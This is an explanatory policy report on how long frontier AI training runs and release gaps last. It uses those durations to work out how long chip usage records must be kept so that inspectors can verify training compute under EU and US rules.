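# Duration of frontier AI training runs and the gap before model release

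## Training runs, usage records and the retention question

A training run is the computation that turns data into an AI model. It adjusts the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, step by step until the model performs well. The largest runs, which produce what the industry calls frontier models, need so much arithmetic that a developer has to keep thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months.

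Few organisations own that many chips, so governments know where to look. If operators logged what their chips did, an inspector could later reconstruct how a model was trained. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) develops this idea into a full monitoring proposal. But logs take up space and can expose trade secrets, so operators will not want to keep them for ever, and any rule that requires logs must also set a retention period. If that period is too short, records from the first months of training will be deleted before an inspector sees them. How long it needs to be depends on how long training takes and how much time passes between the end of training and release.

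### From first training step to release

Training a model from scratch begins with pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage. The developer sets the weights to random values and trains the model on a very large body of text, code and other data. At each step, the model predicts missing or upcoming pieces of the data, and the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The total amount of calculation is the run's compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure does not wipe out the whole run. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text fluently but follows instructions badly.

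Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. The developer may fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This complicates record-keeping because the chips spend much of their time during reinforcement learning generating attempts, which on a chip looks much like inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. A log that sorts chip time into "training" and "inference" could therefore count some training as inference. Developers can also make several models from one base model, each with its own post-training.

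Staff and outside evaluators then test what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities and try to break its safeguards. Testing does not change the weights, but a bad result may lead to more post-training, which makes the date of the last training step later. Around the same time, the developer may begin internal deployment, the use of the model by its own staff and systems. Selected partners, perhaps a few business customers or a government testing body, often get access after that. The last stage, which some models never reach, is general release, when the public can use the model through an app or a programming interface, or download the weights.

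The stages overlap and their order varies, but two intervals matter for retention. The training span is the calendar time from the first training step to the last, including pauses. The release gap is the time from the last training step to release, including any testing, internal deployment and partner access after the weights stop changing.

### What a usage record could contain

A usage record is a log entry showing what an AI chip or cluster did and when. A minimal record might hold a chip's serial number, start and end times, and a measure of how hard the chip was working. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a somewhat fuller version, a low-detail registry in which data-centre operators record whether each workload was training or inference, which model and project it served, and how large it was. Such a registry is weak evidence by itself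 because nobody re-runs the work to check the entries. An operator could probably falsify them, and could also enter one large workload as several small ones.

Instruments outside the chip can provide a check that does not depend on trusting the operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which devices that both sides have vetted would log a random sample of the data passing between server racks, servers or possibly individual chips. Other sensors would record the chips' power draw. An analyst could then compare the logged traffic with what the declared workload should have produced.

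The most informative records are those of the weights. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software briefly halts the chip at random moments, copies the weights in its memory and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only that exact copy could produce. The timing must be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand. One chip holds only a slice of a large model, so this snapshot can identify a run but not describe it. The developer therefore keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings and intermediate copies of the full weights. An inspector can match the snapshot to the transcript, then re-run a few short segments of the training to check whether they produce roughly the same weights. Shavit considered making this last test reliable an open problem, because the existing procedures relied on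 rules of thumb and researchers had already found ways to fool some of them.

These records differ in size. A fingerprint takes almost no space, while each set of intermediate weights may take terabytes, and Shavit counts storing them until inspection among the system's running costs. A snapshot is of little use to an inspector without its transcript, so keeping the small records for years achieves little if the large ones are deleted early. If the transcript is deleted after six months, for example, a fingerprint kept for two years can no longer be matched against it.

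### Why an inspector would want them

Usage records can be used to check total compute. A domestic regulator might require developers to report or seek approval for any run above a certain number of FLOP, and a treaty might ban runs above some limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would require parties to accept continuous on-site verification of total chip usage at declared clusters, to ensure that no prohibited large-scale training takes place there. Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran and the operations each performed per day, so every missing month of records lowers the calculated total.

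The other use is to confirm that a declared run is the run that took place. Measuring compute is not enough for this, because a rule may concern the content of the training data or the share of steps that used reinforcement learning. Shavit lists both among the things an inspector could verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes between checking that a declared workload is accurate and checking that there are no major undeclared ones. An inspector needs assurance on both, because an accurate account of one run does not rule out a second, undeclared run.

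Records from the start of the run are especially important for this second use. A developer could present one long run as a series of short ones, each beginning from the weights where the previous one stopped, so that no single piece crosses a threshold. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that every run begin from random weights generated from a short seed by a publicly known procedure. An inspector can then confirm that the history goes back to an untrained model. That check requires the earliest records, which are the first to be deleted under a fixed retention period.

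### No logging duty is known to be in force

As of early December 2026, no government is known to require operators to keep chip-level usage records of this kind. The evidence for this is strongest for US federal measures. The claim is less certain for the European Union, China and individual US states, where it rests on a lack of known examples.

The nearest federal measure is an export-control rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It restricts exports to overseas data centres that supply significant amounts of remote compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the rule's effective date as 19 November. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who their customers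 are and who owns them. The rule's summary does not mention logging what the chips compute. However, the rule amends Part 762 of the export regulations, which covers record-keeping, so anyone drafting a retention rule should check the amended text for duties that might overlap.

Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which concerns where chips are. The version Huizenga (2026) offered in the House in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would require exported chips to carry a mechanism for verifying whether someone had illegally diverted them. It would let the government keep a record of each chip's location and current user. It exempts chips inside the United States, so it would not cover a training run in a Texas data centre. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had agreed by 4 December to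 put the Act into the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence software to guard against smuggling. The system covers more than 100,000 chips and infers their location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Because the software already collects data from servers, it might one day collect usage records too. For now it is meant for locating chips, and Nvidia requires it, rather than any law.

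The hardware for trustworthy logging is also immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several designs for metering compute on the chip. One uses security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, to count down a usage allowance as the chip performs authorised computations. Another seals the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer and tallies the FLOP. The review cites a rating of "low technological readiness" for on-chip mechanisms and notes that there are no working prototypes. It suggests repurposing existing counters for domestic rules in the near term, where providers cooperate, and saving the sealed designs for international verification. An early retention rule would therefore probably apply to logs that the operator's own systems produce.

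### The rolling deletion clock

Suppose a rule does set a retention period *R*. The system then deletes each record when its age reaches *R*, regardless of which run it belongs to or whether that run has finished. At any moment, the log therefore reaches back exactly *R*.

Let *t*₀ be the date of the first record in a model's training history, meaning all the chip use that produced its final weights, and let *A* be the moment when an inspector secures the records. Whatever survives at *A* dates from *A* − *R* or later. The first record is among the survivors only if *t*₀ is no earlier than *A* − *R*, which rearranges to:

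*R* ≥ *A* − *t*₀

If the first record survives, so do all the later ones, and the history is complete. *A* is the date on which someone copies the log or orders the operator to stop deleting records. There is no deadline for the analysis after that.

When a model's release prompts the inspection, the right-hand side splits into three intervals that follow one another without a break:

*A* − *t*₀ = training span + release gap + inspection delay

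The inspection delay is the time from the event that prompts the inspection, here the release, until the records are secure. For easy arithmetic, the invented model has a training span of 4 months, a release gap of 3 months and an inspection delay of 2 months. These numbers are not estimates. The retention period has to be at least 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 months. Under a 6-month rule, the log would shrink as follows.

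| Months since first training step | Event | Training records already deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Last training step | None |
| 6 | First record reaches its age limit | Deletion begins |
| 7 | Release | First month |
| 9 | Inspector secures the log | First 3 months |
| 10 | None | All 4 months |

A six-month retention period would cover all of a four-month run if the inspector arrived on the day training stopped. By release day, the first month of records is already gone, and even an immediate inspection could not recover it. In general, the missing period is *A* − *t*₀ − *R* when that is positive, up to the full length of the training run.

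The loss of records could cause a compute check to miss a run that exceeds a legal limit. Shavit puts one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day. If the invented developer ran 10,000 of them for 120 days at 40% of that capacity, the run would use about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector who arrived in month 9 under the 6-month rule would find records for only the last 30 days, which add up to about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the legal threshold were 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the run would appear to be about half the permitted size when it was actually about twice that size. A running total on each chip that never reset would reduce the problem, but it would not show which model the operations were used for.

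Whoever sets *R* must do so before knowing any of the three intervals for the models it will cover, and the developer controls two of them. Too long a period uses more storage and keeps sensitive records for longer than necessary, but a later amendment can shorten it. A period that matches the typical history will be too short for every model that takes longer than usual, and an amendment can't restore records that have already been deleted.

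## Deciding where a training history starts and ends

The retention formula uses the date of the first training step, and splitting its result into a training span and a release gap also requires the date of the last. Both dates are debatable because developers rarely build a model in a single continuous run. A developer may experiment for months, abandon a large run halfway, restart from its weights, and keep updating the model after release.

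An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A developer runs its first small experiment on 1 January. It starts a large run on 1 April and abandons it on 1 June, then starts the final run on 1 July from the abandoned run's weights. Pretraining ends on 1 October and post-training on 1 December. The developer releases the model on 1 January of the next year and makes its last update to the weights on 1 April. The table gives the length of training in months for each choice of start and end.

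| Start | To last pretraining step | To last update before release | To last update ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| First step of the abandoned run | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| First step of the final run | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The developer could truthfully report that training took 3 months, or 15.

### Possible starts

The first step of the final run is usually the easiest start date to establish, and it fits common usage. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu, notes that people discussing compute thresholds or training costs often mean the final run alone. But the final run may not start from random weights. In the example, its starting weights came from two months of earlier training. Shavit's scheme requires an inspector to trace the model back to an untrained state, which would be impossible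 with records that began in July. Starting the history at the final run would also reopen the loophole of passing off one long run as several short ones.

Counting from the abandoned run closes the loophole. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, argues in *Measuring Training Compute* that discarded branches should not count, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. By the same reasoning, an abandoned run should count if any of its weights were reused in the final model. An inspector could check for such reuse with Shavit's random-seed test instead of taking the developer's word.

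Experiments use so much compute that there is a case for starting a training history with the first one. Denain and Wu describe the final run as the last step in a long process that includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and training models that are never released. Records of this work could also reveal a large run disguised as an experiment. But research at a large developer is continuous, and a lesson from a small test can shape models years later. A history that included every such test would have no clear beginning, so no fixed retention period could be sure to cover it.

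### Possible ends

A training history that ended at the last pretraining step would once have covered almost all of the training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of it when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning and other later methods, which can use significant compute and add to a model's abilities. If the history instead ran to the last update ever made, nobody could date its end until the developer had finished with the model, perhaps years after release. The last update before release has a known date by the time an inspector arrives, and ending there covers all the training behind the weights that the public first received.

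The choice of end matters less for retention than the choice of start, because the last training step does not appear in the formula *R* ≥ *A* − *t*₀. A later end lengthens the training span and shortens the release gap by the same amount. In the example, nine months pass between the first step of the abandoned run and release. Counting to the end of pretraining gives six months of training and a three-month gap, while counting to the last update gives eight months of training and a one-month gap.

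Adding a training duration from one source to a release gap from another gives the wrong total if the sources use different end points for training. For example, adding the six-month span to the one-month gap gives 7 months and leaves out post-training, while adding the eight-month span to the three-month gap gives 11 months and counts post-training twice. A published release gap is therefore usable only if it is clear which event it is measured from.

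### How existing rules draw the lines

The most detailed official treatment is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the AI Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the "large pre-training run", the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Any smaller experimental runs before it fall outside the lifecycle. All later development by the same company belongs to the same model, even after the model is on the market, so the lifecycle has no fixed end.

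Under an annex to the guidelines, if a developer starts from existing weights or merges the weights of several models, the compute that trained those weights counts towards the new model's total. In the example, the abandoned run would count. Once a model's total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. A developer whose model is below that threshold must keep tracking the total throughout the model's lifecycle, and an update after release could still take the model over it.

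The annex also covers work that does not directly update the model's weights. Compute used to generate synthetic training data counts if the data is not publicly accessible, including compute for samples the developer discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. It need not count exploratory research that helped only through what its staff learned. It can also leave out the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and of teacher models in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs, although running a teacher to produce private training data can count.

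A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. Under the Commission's indicative test, the modifier takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission thinks few modifications currently exceed the threshold. A modifier that does exceed it has to document only its own changes, so records of the earlier training would have to come from the original developer, if it still has them. The original developer cannot use the one-third test to treat its own model as new, because the Commission regards the result as the same model however much training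 the developer adds.

The EU also asks developers how long training took. The *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the EU's voluntary code of practice, has a "training time" field where developers describe the period they are measuring and give its length in wall-clock days and in hardware days. This version is for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. National authorities get only a range: under 1 month, 1–3 months, 3–6 months or over 6 months. All requests go through the AI Office, and neither version is public.

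The field leaves the choice of start and end to the developer. For the invented model, "final pretraining run, 3 months" and "all training from the first reused weights, 8 months" both seem acceptable. The form also requires only one significant figure, so an entry of 1 × 10² days could mean anything from about 95 to 149 days, a spread of nearly two months. Another field lists the earlier models that a developer modified or fine-tuned, but only those already on the market. A developer that started from its own unreleased weights could truthfully answer "N/A".

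The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires companies that sign the code to keep old versions of this documentation until 10 years after the model goes on the market. That is far longer than any training run, but the documentation is only a summary. A form that gives training time as 90 days doesn't show what any chip did on day 12. The 10-year period also starts when the model reaches the market, whereas a rolling log deletes each record at a fixed age. If chip records had to be kept until some date after release, those from the early months of training could not be deleted before then, but the rule would need another trigger for models that never reach the market.

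The American state laws set compute thresholds but don't define a model's lifecycle. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would therefore be covered, but an inspector who counted only pretraining would wrongly conclude that it was not.

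New York's RAISE Act will use almost the same definition when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the governor signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments of 27 March 2026 removed that provision. A distilled model will fall under the Act only if it meets the compute threshold itself.

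### Wall-clock days and chip-days

The EU form includes both wall-clock days, which count calendar time, and chip-days, which measure the amount of work. Chip-days are the number of chips multiplied by the days each one ran, so a run on 1,000 chips for 30 days and a run on 30,000 chips for one day both use 30,000 chip-days. If the chips are identical and equally busy, the two runs also perform the same number of operations.

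If an inspector secured the log at the moment training ended, a 30-day training run would need 30 days of records and a one-day run would need only one. With a release gap and inspection delay totaling 150 days, those periods would grow to 180 and 151 days. Short runs are more exposed to small gaps in the log, since losing one day of records would remove about 3% of the 30-day run's history and all of the one-day run's.

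Published figures often give only the total work done in a training run, which isn't enough to tell how long the run lasted. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, the documentation for an image model lists 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or about 8,300 chip-days. The model's compute can be estimated from that figure, but the run would have taken about 83 days on 100 chips and about 8 days on 1,000.

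The sample entry in the *Model Documentation Form* gives both wall-clock time (90 days) and chip-days (400,000 on A100s and 200,000 on H100s). The total of 600,000 chip-days over 90 days works out to an average of about 6,700 chips in use. From the chip-days alone, a reader could not tell this run from a ten-day run on 60,000 chips.

Pauses widen the difference. If a developer stops a run for six weeks to fix a fault, the run adds no chip-days during that time, but its earliest records still get six weeks older, so the training span includes pauses.

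### The definition used from here on

For retention, a training history is best defined as the period from the first training step of the earliest reused weights to the last weight update before release. If the developer reused nothing, the history starts with the final run. If the developer merged several models, the history starts when the first of them began training. In the example, the training span is eight months, from 1 April to 1 December, and the release gap is one month. Updating the weights after release creates a new version, whose history starts on the same date but ends later.

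This definition excludes experiments and discarded runs only when setting the retention period. An operator that logs every chip would also log experiments and keep those records as long as any others, so an inspector could still use them to look for undeclared runs. But because the retention period isn't set to cover experiments, records of some experiments behind a model may be gone by the time the inspector arrives.

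It also leaves out the training of teacher models, which is the more serious omission. A developer could train a very large model, never release it, and sell a smaller one that learned from its outputs. Even complete records of the smaller model's history might not mention the larger run. But if a history included teachers, it would be hard to limit how far back it went. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 on the EU market on 23 April 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model, but lists GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data for it. A history that included teachers would have to go back to the start of GPT-5.4's training, then to any models that had generated data for GPT-5.4, and so on. It is more practical to treat a large teacher as a model with its own training history, which an inspector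 has to examine before the records expire.

Synthetic data causes a similar but smaller problem. If a developer spends two months generating private data before the first training step, that work falls before *t*₀ but counts towards the EU's compute total. An inspector checking that total would need records from those two months as well as the training history.

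## Working out how long pretraining took

Pretraining usually makes up most of the training span, but developers seldom publish how long it took. They more often publish a chip count, total chip-hours, or the size of the model and its data. Outsiders have to work out the duration from those figures, and different methods can give answers that differ by weeks, even for a well-documented model.

### Dates, chip-hours and compute

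The simplest method is to subtract the start date from the end date in a published training log. The result includes pauses and breakdowns, as a retention rule requires. A daily log is accurate to about a day, but many published dates are much vaguer. The model card in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on one of its earlier model families, gives the training dates as "between January 2023 and July 2023". That could be anywhere from 151 to 211 days, depending on the exact start and end dates. The period also covers every model in the family, so each model may have trained for less time.

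If a developer publishes chip-hours, the calculation is:

days = chip-hours ÷ (number of chips × 24)

The number of chips is usually the least reliable input. Developers tend to publish the most they used at once, and if part of the run used fewer, the true duration was longer than the calculated one. The chip-hours may also include other models or later stages of training, which makes the calculated duration too long. The calculation leaves out pauses.

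The third method starts from compute:

days = *C* ÷ (*N* × *s* × 86,400)

Here *C* is the total FLOP, *N* is the number of chips, *s* is the speed each chip actually achieved in FLOP per second, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. If the developer hasn't published *C*, the usual estimate is 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations.

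Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those active weights count toward the compute estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion weights in total but activates 49 billion per token. Using the total would make the estimates of compute and duration about 33 times too high.

The achieved speed is another common source of error, because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for Llama 3.1 list the H100's theoretical peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit. An analyst who assumes that chips reach 40% of peak but picks the wrong precision will be off by a factor of two. NVIDIA's formula for training time instead divides the total tokens by the tokens processed per second, a rate outsiders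 rarely know for a real run. At 161,280 tokens per second, a trillion tokens take about 72 days.

Errors in the inputs compound. If the compute figure is 20% too high and the speed 20% too low, the estimated duration is 50% too long. Even with accurate inputs, the method gives only productive time, because it leaves out time lost to breakdowns and repeated steps.

Calculating duration from a compute figure can also be circular. Epoch AI estimates missing compute figures in its model database either by counting operations from a model's architecture and data, which it prefers when it has enough information, or by working from the hardware and how long it ran. A figure based on hardware already depends on an assumed duration, so dividing it by the number of chips and their speed would only return that duration.

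### Llama 3.1 405B by all three methods

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, in July 2024. It published enough about the model to try all three methods, although the information on dates is misleading.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports on interruptions during a 54-day "snapshot period" of pretraining, which some readers have taken for the whole run. The technology site Notebookcheck, for example, reported that pretraining took "over 54 days". There were 466 interruptions in that period, or one about every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the settings and data. It traced about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

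The paper's other figures confirm that 54 days was only part of the run. Meta trained on up to 16,384 H100s, each achieving about 400 trillion FLOP per second in the main configuration. In 54 days without a break, they would have performed 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta puts the pretraining total at 3.8 × 10²⁵, so at least a fifth of the work must have happened outside the window.

Chip-hours give a longer estimate. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, or 1,882 hours (78 days) on each of 16,384 chips. The card also lists a total of 39.3 million hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1. Notebookcheck mistakenly attributed that total to the 405B model alone, which would put the run at 100 days.

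The chip count is less certain than the chip-hours. "Up to" 16,384 means Meta sometimes used fewer, and the paper lists one pretraining configuration with only 8,192 chips but doesn't state how long Meta used it. If a quarter of the chip-hours came from that smaller configuration, the run took 98 days.

The compute method starts with the total computation used in training. Meta's model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta published. At 400 trillion FLOP per second on each of 16,384 chips, that computation takes 67 days.

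| Method | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 54-day window, no start or end date for the run | More than 54 days |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million hours, 16,384 chips | 78 days |
| Compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16,384 chips, 400 trillion FLOP per second | 67 days |

Most of the 11-day gap between the last two results is probably lost time. Meta reports that more than 90% of elapsed time was spent on useful training. At exactly 90%, 67 days of useful training would take 75 days.

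The 67-day figure may also leave out a later stage, in which Meta trained the model on about 800 billion tokens of much longer text. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include these. If not, this stage adds nearly 4 days at the slower speed Meta reports for long text. With both corrections, the total is about 79 days.

The match with 78 days is partly luck, because Meta's useful share was somewhat above 90%, which would shorten the result, while the stage on 8,192 chips would lengthen it. The model card's hours may also include some post-training. For setting a retention period, 78 days is the best of the three figures, but it needs a margin because the smaller configuration could have added weeks.

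### Historical runs with better records

Some older models have better records. The best documented is BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained in 2022 while keeping a public log. The run lasted 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July. It used about 1.08 million chip-hours on 384 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Dividing the chip-hours by the number of chips also gives 117 days. The two methods agree because the number of chips stayed nearly constant.

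Meta published a logbook for OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that it trained on 992 A100s between late 2021 and early 2022. The run took about two months, with at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures. The compute method gives only 25 days, based on about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 300 billion tokens and the highest speed Meta reported, 147 trillion FLOP per second per chip. Restarts, repeated work and slower stretches probably explain most of the difference. The 10% allowance for downtime used for Llama 3.1 would have been far too small here.

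The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, the base for several of its later models, in December 2024. Pretraining took about 2.66 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China. That is 54 days, as long as Meta's snapshot, but it covers all of pretraining. V3's training took 2.788 million GPU-hours in total, or 57 days.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI research tools, includes a test case that misstates V3's total as "2,788M" chip-hours, a thousand times too many. At that figure, training on 2,048 chips would have taken 155 years, so converting chip-hours into days is a quick way to catch such errors.

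All these runs are now out of date. BLOOM and OPT-175B each used about a hundredth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute, and even DeepSeek-V3 is two years old.

### Open models of 2025 and 2026

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, checked the documentation of 41 newer, publicly downloadable models or groups of models against 24 criteria for disclosing how pretraining was done. Only two met the criterion for development time, and only two met the one for training compute.

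Some developers who failed the strict criteria had still published useful numbers, such as chip-hours without enough detail about which stage they covered. But the sample probably overstates how much developers disclose, since a model normally needed a technical report to be included.

Developers do not always disclose more about newer models. DeepSeek's first three entries each met 6 of the 24 criteria, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2026, met 3. Olmo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes its training data and code. It gained credit over OLMo 2 for describing its hardware, but lost the credit OLMo 2 had received for reporting how much compute the final training used. Knowing the type of chip is little help in estimating duration without chip-hours or a compute total.

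For example, DeepSeek's detailed description of how it pretrained both versions of DeepSeek-V4 includes the learning rates but no chip count, chip-hours or dates. The larger model, V4-Pro, trained on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active weights, so its compute was about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip averaged 350 trillion FLOP per second, close to what Llama 3.1's chip-hours imply once downtime is included, pretraining would have taken 157 days on 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, or 32 days on 10,000.

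V4's training also ran into instability, where the model's error suddenly jumps. After each jump, DeepSeek's software rolled the run back a short way and temporarily switched to a safer method that added about 20% to the time per step. DeepSeek describes the overall slowdown as negligible. Still, rollbacks can make the token count understate the calendar time, because the developer counts each batch of data once even if the chips processed it twice.

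Pretraining time can be estimated for Apertus, a fully open model that Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 4,096 Nvidia GH200s, each of which contains an H100-class processor. If each GH200 performed 300 to 400 trillion FLOP per second, pretraining would take 45 to 59 days, excluding any pauses. The same calculation for other large open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, would need a chip count as well as the size of the model and its data.

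Developers of smaller models sometimes report the duration directly. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models trained on a public supercomputer in Spain, gives effective pretraining times of 36 days for the 2-billion-weight model and 49 days for the 7-billion-weight model. The 40-billion-weight model was still training, and its developers expected it to need about 215 days.

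The calendar times were longer still. The computer was new and had faulty chips, someone had to restart the job by hand after every error, and once other users had access, each restart had to wait in a queue. A developer that shares a machine can therefore take much longer to train a modest model than Meta took to train a much larger one.

Using few chips, like sharing a machine, can lengthen a training run. *SHARE* (2026), which presents a set of models for the humanities and social sciences, reports training a model with 4 billion weights on eight A100s for 656 hours, or 27 days. That is about 5,200 chip-hours. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly 6,000 times as many chip-hours but took only about three times as long.

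| Model | Year of release or report | Chips | Basis | Pretraining, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 384 A100 | Logged dates | 117 |
| OPT-175B | 2022 | 992 A100 | Log | About 60 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | Up to 16,384 H100 | Chip-hours | 78 or more |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800 | Chip-hours | 54 |
| Salamandra 7B | 2025 | Shared cluster | Developer's figure, effective time | 49 |
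| Salamandra 40B | 2025 | Shared cluster | Developer's forecast, effective time | 215 |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 4,096 GH200 | Compute | 45–59, without pauses |
| SHARE-4B | 2026 | 8 A100 | Developer's figure | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | Unknown | Compute, with assumed chip counts | 32 (10,000 chips) to 157 (2,048 chips) |

The two longest pretraining times based on a developer's figure, 215 and 117 days, are both for runs on public research computers. A retention period based only on the companies with the most chips could be too short for a developer with fewer chips, if the rule also covers that developer.

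### Epoch AI's trend

Emberson (2024) reported for Epoch AI that training runs were getting longer (*The length of time spent training notable models is growing*). Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

To get this figure, Epoch used 38 language models that were among the five largest by compute when they were published and for which it had an estimate of training duration. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date, so the slope gives a constant percentage growth rate. It calculated the interval by refitting the line to many random resamples of the data.

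Training time that grows 1.4 times per year doubles about every two years and is about 7.5 times longer after six. At 1.3 times per year, the six-year increase is 4.8 times, and at 1.5 it is 11.4 times, so small differences in the rate matter a lot to anyone writing a rule meant to last for years. Epoch calculates that economic pressures should stop runs growing much beyond nine months, so the trend may not continue.

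Epoch's page still showed a trend of 1.4 times per year on 4 December 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists more than 3,700 models in the underlying database and an update on 24 November, but the page describes a fixed set of 38 models, which may not include the newer entries. Until someone repeats the calculation on the current data, the figure is better evidence about the years up to 2025 than about 2026.

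The trend is also a poor guide to any particular run. Llama 3.1 405B took about 78 days. If durations grew 1.4 times per year, a similar model released in December 2026 would take about 175 days. But DeepSeek-V3, released five months after Llama 3.1, took 54 days. The slope also doesn't show how far above the trend line the longest runs are.

### The runs that are missing from the data

Epoch's sample includes only models whose training time can be estimated, and the leading closed developers rarely publish enough information for that. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that the big laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that disclosing some of its figures would hurt the company competitively.

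Average training durations can come out too low when developers don't disclose their longer runs. In a hypothetical year with five large models, two have published durations of 60 and 90 days, and the other three each took an undisclosed 150 days. The published average would be 75 days, while the true average would be 120. If closed developers disclosed more in earlier years than they do now, a gap like this would also make training durations seem to grow more slowly than they really do.

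The bias could also go the other way. Closed developers tend to have more chips, which shortens a run of any given size, so their undisclosed runs might be shorter than the published ones. The available data don't show which effect is larger. Epoch calculated its interval of 1.3 to 1.5 by resampling the same 38 models, so the interval doesn't account for models missing from the sample.

Outsiders can try to estimate missing training durations with the compute method, but for closed models they have to guess the compute too. Anthropic's chief science officer states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates have typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) cites McCandlish's clarification that this figure includes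 post-training, so pretraining alone used even less. The statement covers only "most" of the models, and Anthropic's largest may have used more.

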